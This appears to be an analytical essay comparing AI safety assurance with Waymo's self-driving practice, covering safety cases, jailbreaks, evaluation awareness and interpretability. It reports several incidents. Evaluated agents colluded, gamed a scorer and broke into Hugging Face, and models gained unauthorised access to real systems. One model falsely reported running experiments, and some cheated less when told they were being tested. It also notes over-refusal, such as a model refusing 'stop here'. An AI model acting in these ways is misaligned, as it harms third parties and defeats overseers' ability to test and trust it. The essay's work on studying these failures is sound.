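Suppose a pharmacy chain installs an assistant whose only tools look up a customer's prescription, check the stock, and pass the conversation to a pharmacist. It can't change a prescription, because it has no tool for that. Ordinary software enforces this limit, so the limit holds even if the model behaves strangely.

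The assistant can still say something dangerous. Suppose the pharmacy wants it to answer questions about stock but not about medicine, and a customer asking for more ibuprofen mentions taking twice the maximum dose. The model has to detect that the conversation has left its ODD, just as a car has to detect thickening fog. If it does, it can hand the customer over to a pharmacist, which is a good safe state as long as one is on duty.

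A general agent is much harder to bound. Even with only a web browser and a command line, it can send money, delete files or write new tools. Its users choose the tasks after the developer has finished testing. A developer could define the ODD as editing code on a company's computers, but the danger of a command would still depend on details such as whether a database holds live customer records or a copy. The company using the agent can make it easier to assess, though less general, by giving it only the copy, capping its spending and requiring a person to approve payments.

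Limiting a system to a short list of permitted actions doesn't make it safe. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models in Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. One program transcribes the driver's words, and a language model then picks a script that would operate the car. The researchers spoke 30 commands to each model on a laptop. When they said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. In another trial, the transcription of a command to slow down and move right was blank, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left. Changing lanes was a permitted action, but a blank command should have led to no action.

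The models were also slow. The fastest took an average of 1.8 seconds from speech to script, and a car at 65 miles per hour travels 53 metres in that time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds, or about 3 kilometres at that speed. Feakins and colleagues present these results to show that such failures happen, not to estimate how often. All four models are older than the best ones of late 2026.

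### Who assures a model that someone else built

A chatbot should often refuse a worrying request, but a car should not refuse a passenger's instruction to stop. OpenAI could hardly have tested GPT-3.5 Turbo for every vehicle, and a carmaker that uses the model can't retrain it from scratch.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes this as a gap between two kinds of safety work. Upstream work examines a general model's capabilities, such as whether it could help somebody make a bomb, while downstream work examines a finished product where people will use it. Waymo does most of both. It used Gemini to train one component, but it tests the whole car and decides when the software changes.

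A pharmacy that rents a model has neither advantage. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the supplier may update the model outside the customer's control, so the customer can't freeze the version it assessed. Koopman wants Waymo to restart its mileage count after major updates, but a pharmacy can't do the same if it doesn't know the supplier has updated the model. A contract that fixed the version and required notice of changes would solve this part of the problem.

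Assessing the model upstream for every possible use isn't realistic either. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an electric motor for cars. One design might use one motor and another three, so an engineer approving the motor on its own has to consider every arrangement. In the researchers' experience, this is harder than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

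They suggest that developers tell customers about the general ways a model tends to go wrong, and that customers work out what each would mean in their product. Engineers do something similar for chemical plants, using a method called HAZOP. They go through a list of prompts, such as "omission" and "too much", and ask what would happen if a flow deviated in that way. For the pharmacy assistant, an omission might be leaving out a warning about a drug interaction, and "too much" might be stating ten times the prescribed dose. McDermid and colleagues say that research is still needed on how to connect what the developer may know, such as how often the model garbles numbers, with the pharmacist's knowledge of which errors could kill.

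They also warn about using one model to guard another. If a pharmacy buys an assistant and a separate checker built from the same general model, both may inherit its blind spots, and the pharmacy may not even know that the two are related. Waymo's Driver and Critic might share blind spots in the same way.

### What would count as a mile or a crash

Waymo can express its safety record as crashes per million miles. A language model's developer could count messages, sessions, completed tasks or hours of work. If an agent makes one serious mistake in every 100 tasks, and each task takes 200 commands, its error rate is 1% per task but 0.005% per command. Both figures are correct, but a company could choose the one that looks better, and neither is comparable with the rate for a chatbot that answers one question per session.

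Harm from a language model is also harder to see than a collision. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the person may follow it, fall ill and never link the illness to the advice. Faulty code can go unnoticed in a program for years.

These problems are manageable for a narrow product. The pharmacy could have pharmacists review a random sample of conversations. If they found no dangerous answer among 15,000, the pharmacy could conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the rate was below one in 5,000. It could also put the same questions to its own staff as a human benchmark. A representative sample is harder to draw for a general agent, because the tasks keep changing. Lee and colleagues note that developers often fall back on showing that a system is no worse than an existing one, even though nobody formally certified the existing one.

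Test scores don't fill this gap, partly because they can hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar questions. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged only 85.8% when each had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions.

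Most of this drop is what you would expect from asking more questions. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. The lower figure is therefore little evidence of a new defect in the best models, but it matters to somebody who relies on a model repeatedly. Cheaper and faster models did far worse. Among 12 representative models, consistency ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, although almost all of them could get at least one answer right in nearly every family. A pharmacy that tried each question once and then chose a cheap model could badly overestimate its reliability.

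The exam can't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising. But it can help a company set an ODD. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. The pharmacy could therefore ask customers to type a prescription number instead of sending a photograph of the bottle.

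### One model, two releases

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limits its strongest model mainly by who is using it and what they ask. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model, both released on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, but a weaker model answered requests that touched on certain subjects, such as cybersecurity. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and run infrastructure.

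Anthropic kept this arrangement for the November release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, 2026). Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can now apply to use Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security teams, who need to find the same weaknesses attackers look for.

This resembles Waymo's practice of excluding some conditions at first and adding them later. The subjects that Fable won't handle are outside its ODD, and the weaker model provides a safe state. Anthropic has also widened the limits after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The aim was to stop blocking harmless questions.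 Those errors are easy to find because users complain about them, but someone who gets past a safeguard has no reason to report it. A developer will therefore tend to have better evidence for loosening its limits than for tightening them.

Waymo also controls how many miles a new release drives. A developer could similarly limit the number of ordinary mistakes by capping a new model's sessions. If the model deleted a user's files once in every 100,000 sessions, a cap of 200,000 sessions would limit the expected number of deletions to two while the developer looked for the fault.

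A cap does much less against deliberate misuse. Waymo can estimate crash rates because most people around its cars aren't trying to cause a crash. Suppose that one oddly worded request in ten million gets past a model's safeguards. Ordinary users will almost never write it, but an attacker can search for the wording and post it online, and then it may work for everyone who reads the post. The developer could measure the failure rate under typical use accurately and still learn almost nothing about this danger. The harm may also be out of proportion to the number of uses, since an attacker needs working attack code only once. Checking who the users are is therefore a better control than limiting the number of sessions, although an approved organisation can still have a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

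Events in June 2026 showed that even heavy testing can settle little. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, government bodies and outside firms had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that broadly unlocks the blocked abilities. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable and a second model. Anthropic understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak, and it shut off both models for all customers to comply.

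The jailbreak may not have been very dangerous. Anthropic wrote that the demonstration it saw had exposed a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also suspected that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. The shutdown shows that a developer can withdraw a model from everyone at once, much as Waymo can take its whole fleet off the freeways, though a developer couldn't withdraw a stolen copy.

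The models returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Unlike a road user who meets a Waymo, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic could make this harder by closing accounts that keep triggering the filter. The 99% figure also applies only to a technique that Anthropic already knew about.

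### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed another kind of staged release, for use inside AI companies. AI models increasingly help to develop their successors, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for legislation to limit the speed of this process. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will itself try a 14-day wait.

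Waymo's employees usually ride in its cars before the public does. Amodei's rule could reverse that order, because it restricts only research on new capabilities, and customers could be using the model during the waiting period. This makes sense if the main danger is that models improve faster than people can check them. People can learn from a safety record only if the system changes slowly enough for evidence to accumulate, and the waiting period directly addresses that condition.

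But a waiting period provides evidence only through the tests run during it. Suppose evaluators run 10,000 realistic tasks a day and the model never does anything dangerous. After 14 days, they could rule out a rate above one in about 47,000 tasks with 95% confidence, and after 60 days, a rate above one in 200,000. If the company then gave the model a million research tasks a day, even the 60-day result would be consistent with up to five dangerous actions a day. Waymo ties its caps to evidence, raising them as it learns that a release is performing well. Amodei also wants mandatory testing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block dangerous models. The waiting period would be much more useful with those measures than alone.

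A waiting period would gain little time, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they aren't independent, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

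In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres per hour. Häggström thinks the driver should stop, and that Anthropic's 14 days amount to slowing to 85. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A Waymo can pull over in dense fog without the risk that a rival will get ahead, so its example doesn't resolve this disagreement.

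### Safety cases without a crash record

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing risk. A safety case concerns a single system. Buhl and colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the scope (the system and setting covered), the objectives (how safe the system must be), the arguments, and the evidence.

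In another proposal from 2024, Clymer and colleagues describe four arguments a developer could make about an advanced model. McDermid and colleagues summarise the four and criticise two of them, inability and deference.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Nearest equivalent at Waymo | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | None, since any car can kill | Testers may fail to bring out an ability that the model has |
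| Control | Safeguards would prevent the catastrophe | The validation layer and limits on where cars drive | Attackers look for ways round the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended | The testing and the crash record | Behaviour in tests may differ from behaviour in use |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the model safe | The Critic's review of driving logs | The adviser may share the model's faults |

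The simplest safety argument is inability, meaning that the model can't cause serious harm, but developers lose this argument as their models improve. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that people could misuse the model to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. For cyberattacks, the company therefore has to argue from control, meaning that its safeguards prevent such harm. The jailbreak of June 2026 is directly relevant to that argument.

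Later templates help developers organise a case, but they can't supply the missing evidence. Lee and colleagues sort claims into types, such as those about what a model can do and those about the constraints on it. They also list seven kinds of evidence, including experiments, expert opinion and data from real use. They apply their template to an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Officials can check the system's judgements on this bounded task against their own, but developers have no comparable way to check a claim that a general model won't help anyone build a biological weapon.

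Waymo can predict its crash rate, release the software and see whether the prediction was right. Language model developers hope never to see a catastrophe, so they would have little data for checking a predicted catastrophe rate. Four years of public chatbot use without a catastrophe would, by the rule of three, rule out only rates above one every 16 months, and the models in the early years were much weaker. Waymo has a milder version of this problem with deaths, but it can also study serious injuries and near misses.

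A framework from Google DeepMind calls for a safety case showing that incidents will stay below a set number, which is an odd target if one incident could be a catastrophe. McDermid and colleagues propose counting an incident each time a safeguard has to step in, as an equivalent of a near miss. If several safeguards would all have to fail before anyone was hurt, a developer could learn from the first failure well before the others. This is a good idea, but the counts need careful interpretation. Anthropic deliberately tuned Fable's safeguards to catch some harmless requests, so a raw count would probably consist largely of false alarms, and it would leave out every attack that the safeguards failed to detect.

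In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement under heavy commercial pressure to approve, and companies could carry on much as before with the auditors' approval. A safety case about deployment may also come too late. Thieves could steal an unreleased model, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Westover would rather restrict AI research now and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

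This criticism is persuasive for catastrophic risks, but it doesn't apply to every language model. The pharmacy could make a respectable safety case from reviewed conversations, limited tools and a comparison with its own staff. Waymo's approvals also rest on expert judgement, but that judgement can later be checked against its crash record, whereas a developer's claim about a rare catastrophe may go untested until the catastrophe happens.

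Outsiders also depend on developers for most of the evidence. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) links to a redacted risk report from August. But Amodei concedes in the essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball highlights this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026). Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee. McDermid and colleagues see merit in a further step, in which a separate team would write a "risk case" giving the regulator every reason to think that the model is dangerous.

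## Language models that behave differently when tested

A test result predicts how a system will behave in use only if the system doesn't respond to being tested. Waymo can mostly assume this about its cars, but developers of language models can't, because their models often recognise a test and some behave differently when they do. This may be the deepest difference between cars and language models, since running more tests of the same kind doesn't fix the problem.

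### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning that a scenario looks staged, but in other cases researchers can detect the awareness only from the network's internal activations. A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily act differently, and if it doesn't, its test results are still good evidence.

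The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognize tests is to show it transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which leading models did better than chance but worse than a simple human baseline.

Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal values, to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probes for six models. Given one prompt of each kind, each probe would rank the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this internal signal grew with model size across 15 models, the largest about 260 times as big as the smallest. A probe shows that a network contains information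 that separates tests from ordinary prompts, but not that the model uses it.

The figures are lower when researchers count only models' explicit remarks about being tested. Anthropic found such remarks in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges.

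Anthropic therefore also looks for awareness of being tested that a model doesn't state. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), reports such scores for 32% of transcripts from Claude Opus 5, 35% from Mythos 5.1, 36% from Opus 5.5 and 43% from Mythos 5.2.

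### What recognition does to the results

According to the same post, Anthropic barely estimates how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a serious omission, because the 43% figure could mean very different things depending on that effect.

Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in 1% of its audit transcripts, and awareness of being tested completely suppresses such behaviour in 43% of them. The rate in the other 57% is then about 1.75%, so the model would do something seriously wrong less than twice as often in use as in the audit. For many purposes, an underestimate of that size would be tolerable.

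But this assumes that the scenarios a model recognises as tests are otherwise like the ones it doesn't. Scenarios that give a model a chance to do something terrible tend to be the most contrived, and so are probably the easiest to recognise. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of scenarios, which gave it an opportunity to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In all three, the model often wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic decided not to publish the full results because it didn't trust them to represent real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025). If a model recognises every scenario of some type as a test, developers will learn almost nothing about how it would behave in a real situation of that type, however many tests they run.

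*The Evaluation Differential* proposes giving a model the same task twice, once in a form it recognises as a test and once in a form that looks like ordinary use, and comparing how often it misbehaves. An informal experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, came close to this. The task offered an easy way to cheat, and one version began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Adding that line only reduced Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate from 57% to 53%, but it reduced Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%, so someone who tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would have underestimated its cheating almost fivefold.

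The experiment took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it tentative. Neither version involved real use, so the experiment measures the effect of the label, not the whole gap between testing and deployment. Developers should still publish this kind of measurement for every major model.

Training can widen the gap between how models behave in tests and in use. After OpenAI trained models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims), the models acted covertly less often. But they also became more aware of their situation, so *The Evaluation Differential* raises the possibility that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

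A model that believes it is being tested may also behave badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark with UK government researchers among its authors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases that show why this is dangerous. Claude models taking cybersecurity tests were told they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems.

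*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which researchers raised or lowered test awareness inside several models. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied from model to model. Developers therefore can't correct their test results by assuming that all models behave, say, twice as badly in use as in tests.

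A better remedy is to make tests harder to tell from ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared traditional tests of GPT-5.2 with simulated deployments and real production traffic. It measured the model's awareness of being tested in three ways, including how often a separate copy of GPT-5.2 could detect a test. The model showed far more awareness in traditional tests than in production, while in simulated deployments all three measures were within 2.6 times their production levels. This is progress on testing everyday behaviour, but it helps less with rare, extreme situations, because ordinary traffic contains few of them to imitate.

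### Why cars have a milder version

Driving software has two related problems. The first is overfitting, in which software does better on scenarios like those used to develop it than on others. If Waymo kept adjusting its software until it passed the same 13,000 simulated conflicts, the results would overstate how well it handles new ones. The second is that a network trained partly in simulation can learn to rely on a quirk of the simulation, such as pedestrians who always step back, and then do worse on real streets.

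Engineers can detect overfitting by writing new scenarios. If a car crashes in 1% of familiar conflicts and 3% of unfamiliar ones, testing it on new conflicts will reveal the difference. If a language model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it recognises as tests and 3% of the others, new scenarios may not help, because the model may recognise those as tests too. The evaluators would then measure 1% again and become more confident in an estimate that is too low.

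Waymo can compare its simulations with results from a test track, and its predictions with what happens on the road. A car faces the same problem when another driver runs a red light downtown as when this happens on a track. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their diesel cars to recognise emissions tests, but a language model can learn to tell tests from real use without being programmed to, because its training data includes a lot of text about AI testing and its developers may reward it during training for doing well on tasks that resemble tests.

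### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. METR, which independently evaluates AI models, investigated with help from the AI safety group Redwood Research. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts METR's account, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

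*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly in its own isolated environment, communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, agents found a general way to cheat on the evaluation, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

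According to METR, the agents were apparently trying to find out how the scoring worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says OpenAI had earlier reported that its agents were trying to steal the solutions. METR's explanation is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests. Copying an answer invalidates one result, but agents that work out how the scorer operates may be able to invalidate any result it produces, by scoring well without doing the task well.

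In this incident, the agents behaved very badly during an evaluation and harmed people outside the company. The usual worry about evaluation awareness, that models behave too well in tests, does not cover such cases. At least one agent refused to join in and described the activity as malicious, according to an excerpt in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

METR's findings depend on access that OpenAI controlled. A commenter in that discussion criticised the company's restrictive terms and asked for access and editorial independence like the NTSB's. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the worst investigated more deeply, preferably by independent researchers.

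### Testing before release

Testing a capable agent is a kind of deployment if the agent can reach the outside world. Waymo puts a specialist at the wheel before it tries new software on public roads, and evaluators of agents need an equally dependable safeguard. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice for such tests at the time but no longer is.

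Developers can also miss these failures for months. One of Anthropic's four cases dated from January 2026, but the company found it only in August, after its first search missed a set of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, outside evaluators, not the company's internal tests, caught the publicly disclosed cybersecurity incidents. Because of these disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

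Testing before release still finds many faults, and skipping it would be reckless. But a failure in a test is much more informative than a pass. If a model deletes files it was told to keep, the developer has found a fault whether or not the model detected the test, whereas a model that leaves the files alone may do so only because it is being observed. A safety case built mainly on passes therefore needs other evidence, some of which has to come from watching the model in limited use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* makes this argument about an earlier model, whose most worrying behaviour emerged only when Anthropic's staff were already using it.

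### The case for looking inside

If a model's behaviour can mislead testers, they can examine its network instead. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may reveal something, but they are unreliable. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for models, one that would be very likely to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that attackers could use.

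Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used sparse autoencoders to find combinations of neurons, called features, that each correspond to a single concept. They found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, though Amodei thought even a small model might have a billion. They also traced some of the steps between features. When a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin".

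In one exercise, a team planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. In an essay, Amodei set a goal for Anthropic of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, although he was more confident that a dependable "MRI" for models would arrive within five to ten years.

Since then, Anthropic has made internal analysis part of its pre-release assessments. For Mythos 5.1, the company used a tool that describes in ordinary words a network's internal values at one point in a text. An AI investigator used the tool to look for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written.

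In one case, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". It could not run code in that session, so anyone could have worked out that this was false. The internal descriptions also indicated that the model was "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". If they are right, the model was not simply confused about what it had done. Developers would want to know this because confusion and dishonesty probably need different remedies.

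In another case, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it, and handled this well. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the conversation as a graded exercise. This makes its good conduct weaker evidence of how it would treat a real person.

These readings came from an early version of the model, and mostly from transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how often the patterns occur or what was happening in transcripts that seemed fine. The descriptions can also be wrong. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated significant misalignment, and it released the model. In this case, internal analysis seems to have affected the company's trust in its tests more than its decision to release. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) still lists as a limitation of its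 argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) against a view he once held, that interpretability is a realistic way to make powerful AI highly reliable, and perhaps the only one. He agrees with its supporters that a model's behaviour can be deceptive, but thinks they don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools introduce their own errors, and neurons that mix several concepts are hard to interpret even if the model isn't hiding anything.

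Proving that a model has no feature for deceit is especially hard, because a researcher who finds none may have missed it. In the discussion below *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one commenter suggested that understanding 99.9% of a model would be enough, because developers could run only the part they understood. Another replied that existing explanations captured at best 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they addressed.

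Any detector also has a problem when deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million answers, the probe will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so more than 99% of its flags will be false. It will also miss ten deceptive answers. The probe could be very useful for choosing which transcripts to read, but a company couldn't take the absence of a flag as proof that an answer is honest.

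Nanda still supports interpretability research as one layer among several, because it may fail in different cases from behavioural tests. Waymo's validation layer has a similar role, but it checks every path before the car moves, whereas researchers do much of the internal analysis of language models on a sample of transcripts before release. Probes take little enough computing power to run more widely, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert" to them.

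A safety layer also becomes less useful if developers train against it. If they train a model until a probe stops flagging dishonesty, the model might be honest, or it might be dishonest in a way the probe can't detect. Waymo has the same problem when it trains the Driver to score well with the Critic.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Amodei wants to use interpretability together with other methods, and Nanda later added a note to his post saying that he had overstated Amodei's claim. They differ mainly on how reliable the tools can become. Nanda admits that this is hard to forecast, partly because AIs doing research might make breakthroughs that people wouldn't. The evidence since 2025 favours Nanda's view so far. Anthropic has found real discrepancies with its tools, but nothing published by late 2026 could reliably rule them out in a model.

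Interpretability may be most useful for improving the tests. Researchers can make a model less likely to treat a scenario as a test by steering it, which means adding or subtracting a pattern of internal values while it runs. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than more complicated methods. This work was one of Nanda's reasons for moving his team from trying to understand whole networks to problems where they can check whether a method works.

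### Whether readable reasoning can fill the gap

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. People and other programs can read this text, called a chain of thought, so it might serve the same purpose for a language model as structured representations do at Waymo. For example, if an agent's reasoning mentions deleting a customer's records, a monitor might stop the agent before it deletes them.

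A model's reasoning sometimes includes information that its answer leaves out. When instructions pushed Mythos 5.1 to say that the moon landing was faked, the model identified the claim as false in its reasoning but went along with it because it judged the harm to be low. The answer alone wouldn't have shown whether the model was ignorant or dishonest.

But the reasoning is also incomplete. Anthropic's internal analysis found cases where Mythos 5.1 wrote at length about whether to take a harmful action, although its internal values suggested it had already decided. By the company's measures, unfaithful or illegible reasoning was slightly more common than in Opus 5 but less common than in Mythos 5, so newer models aren't steadily getting worse. Mythos 5.1 was also better than most of its predecessors at controlling the content of its reasoning, which Anthropic considers weak evidence that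 it will be harder to monitor.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its behaviour by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes two conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that inserting or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of reasoning models with publicly available weights. The written reasoning evidently guides behaviour in some cases but has little influence on it in others.

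Waymo's structured representations are incomplete too, because its planner also uses embeddings that people can't read. But engineers can check an object list against video of the street and see, for example, that it omits a cyclist. There is no such recording of why a language model did something, so researchers have to infer the reason from edits, internal readings and later behaviour.

A model's reports about its actions are easier to check, and developers need to check them. While reviewing Fable 5.2's work, peralice at first thought the graders had wrongly accused it of cheating, because its explanations were so convincing. But the code used different numbers from the ones Fable had described. Even records of actions need protection, since 7% of the transcripts METR examined in the OpenAI investigation were spoofed, according to noze.

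Readable reasoning is probably most dependable on difficult tasks. Nanda points out that a model working at the limit of its ability likely has to write down intermediate steps, which makes important information more likely to appear there. A long, complicated plan would then be hard to carry out without leaving traces, but a model can produce a single false sentence without writing any steps first. A commenter on his post also expects that future models may reason in an internal form that people can't read. A monitor would then be like a Waymo engineer who had the embeddings but no object list.
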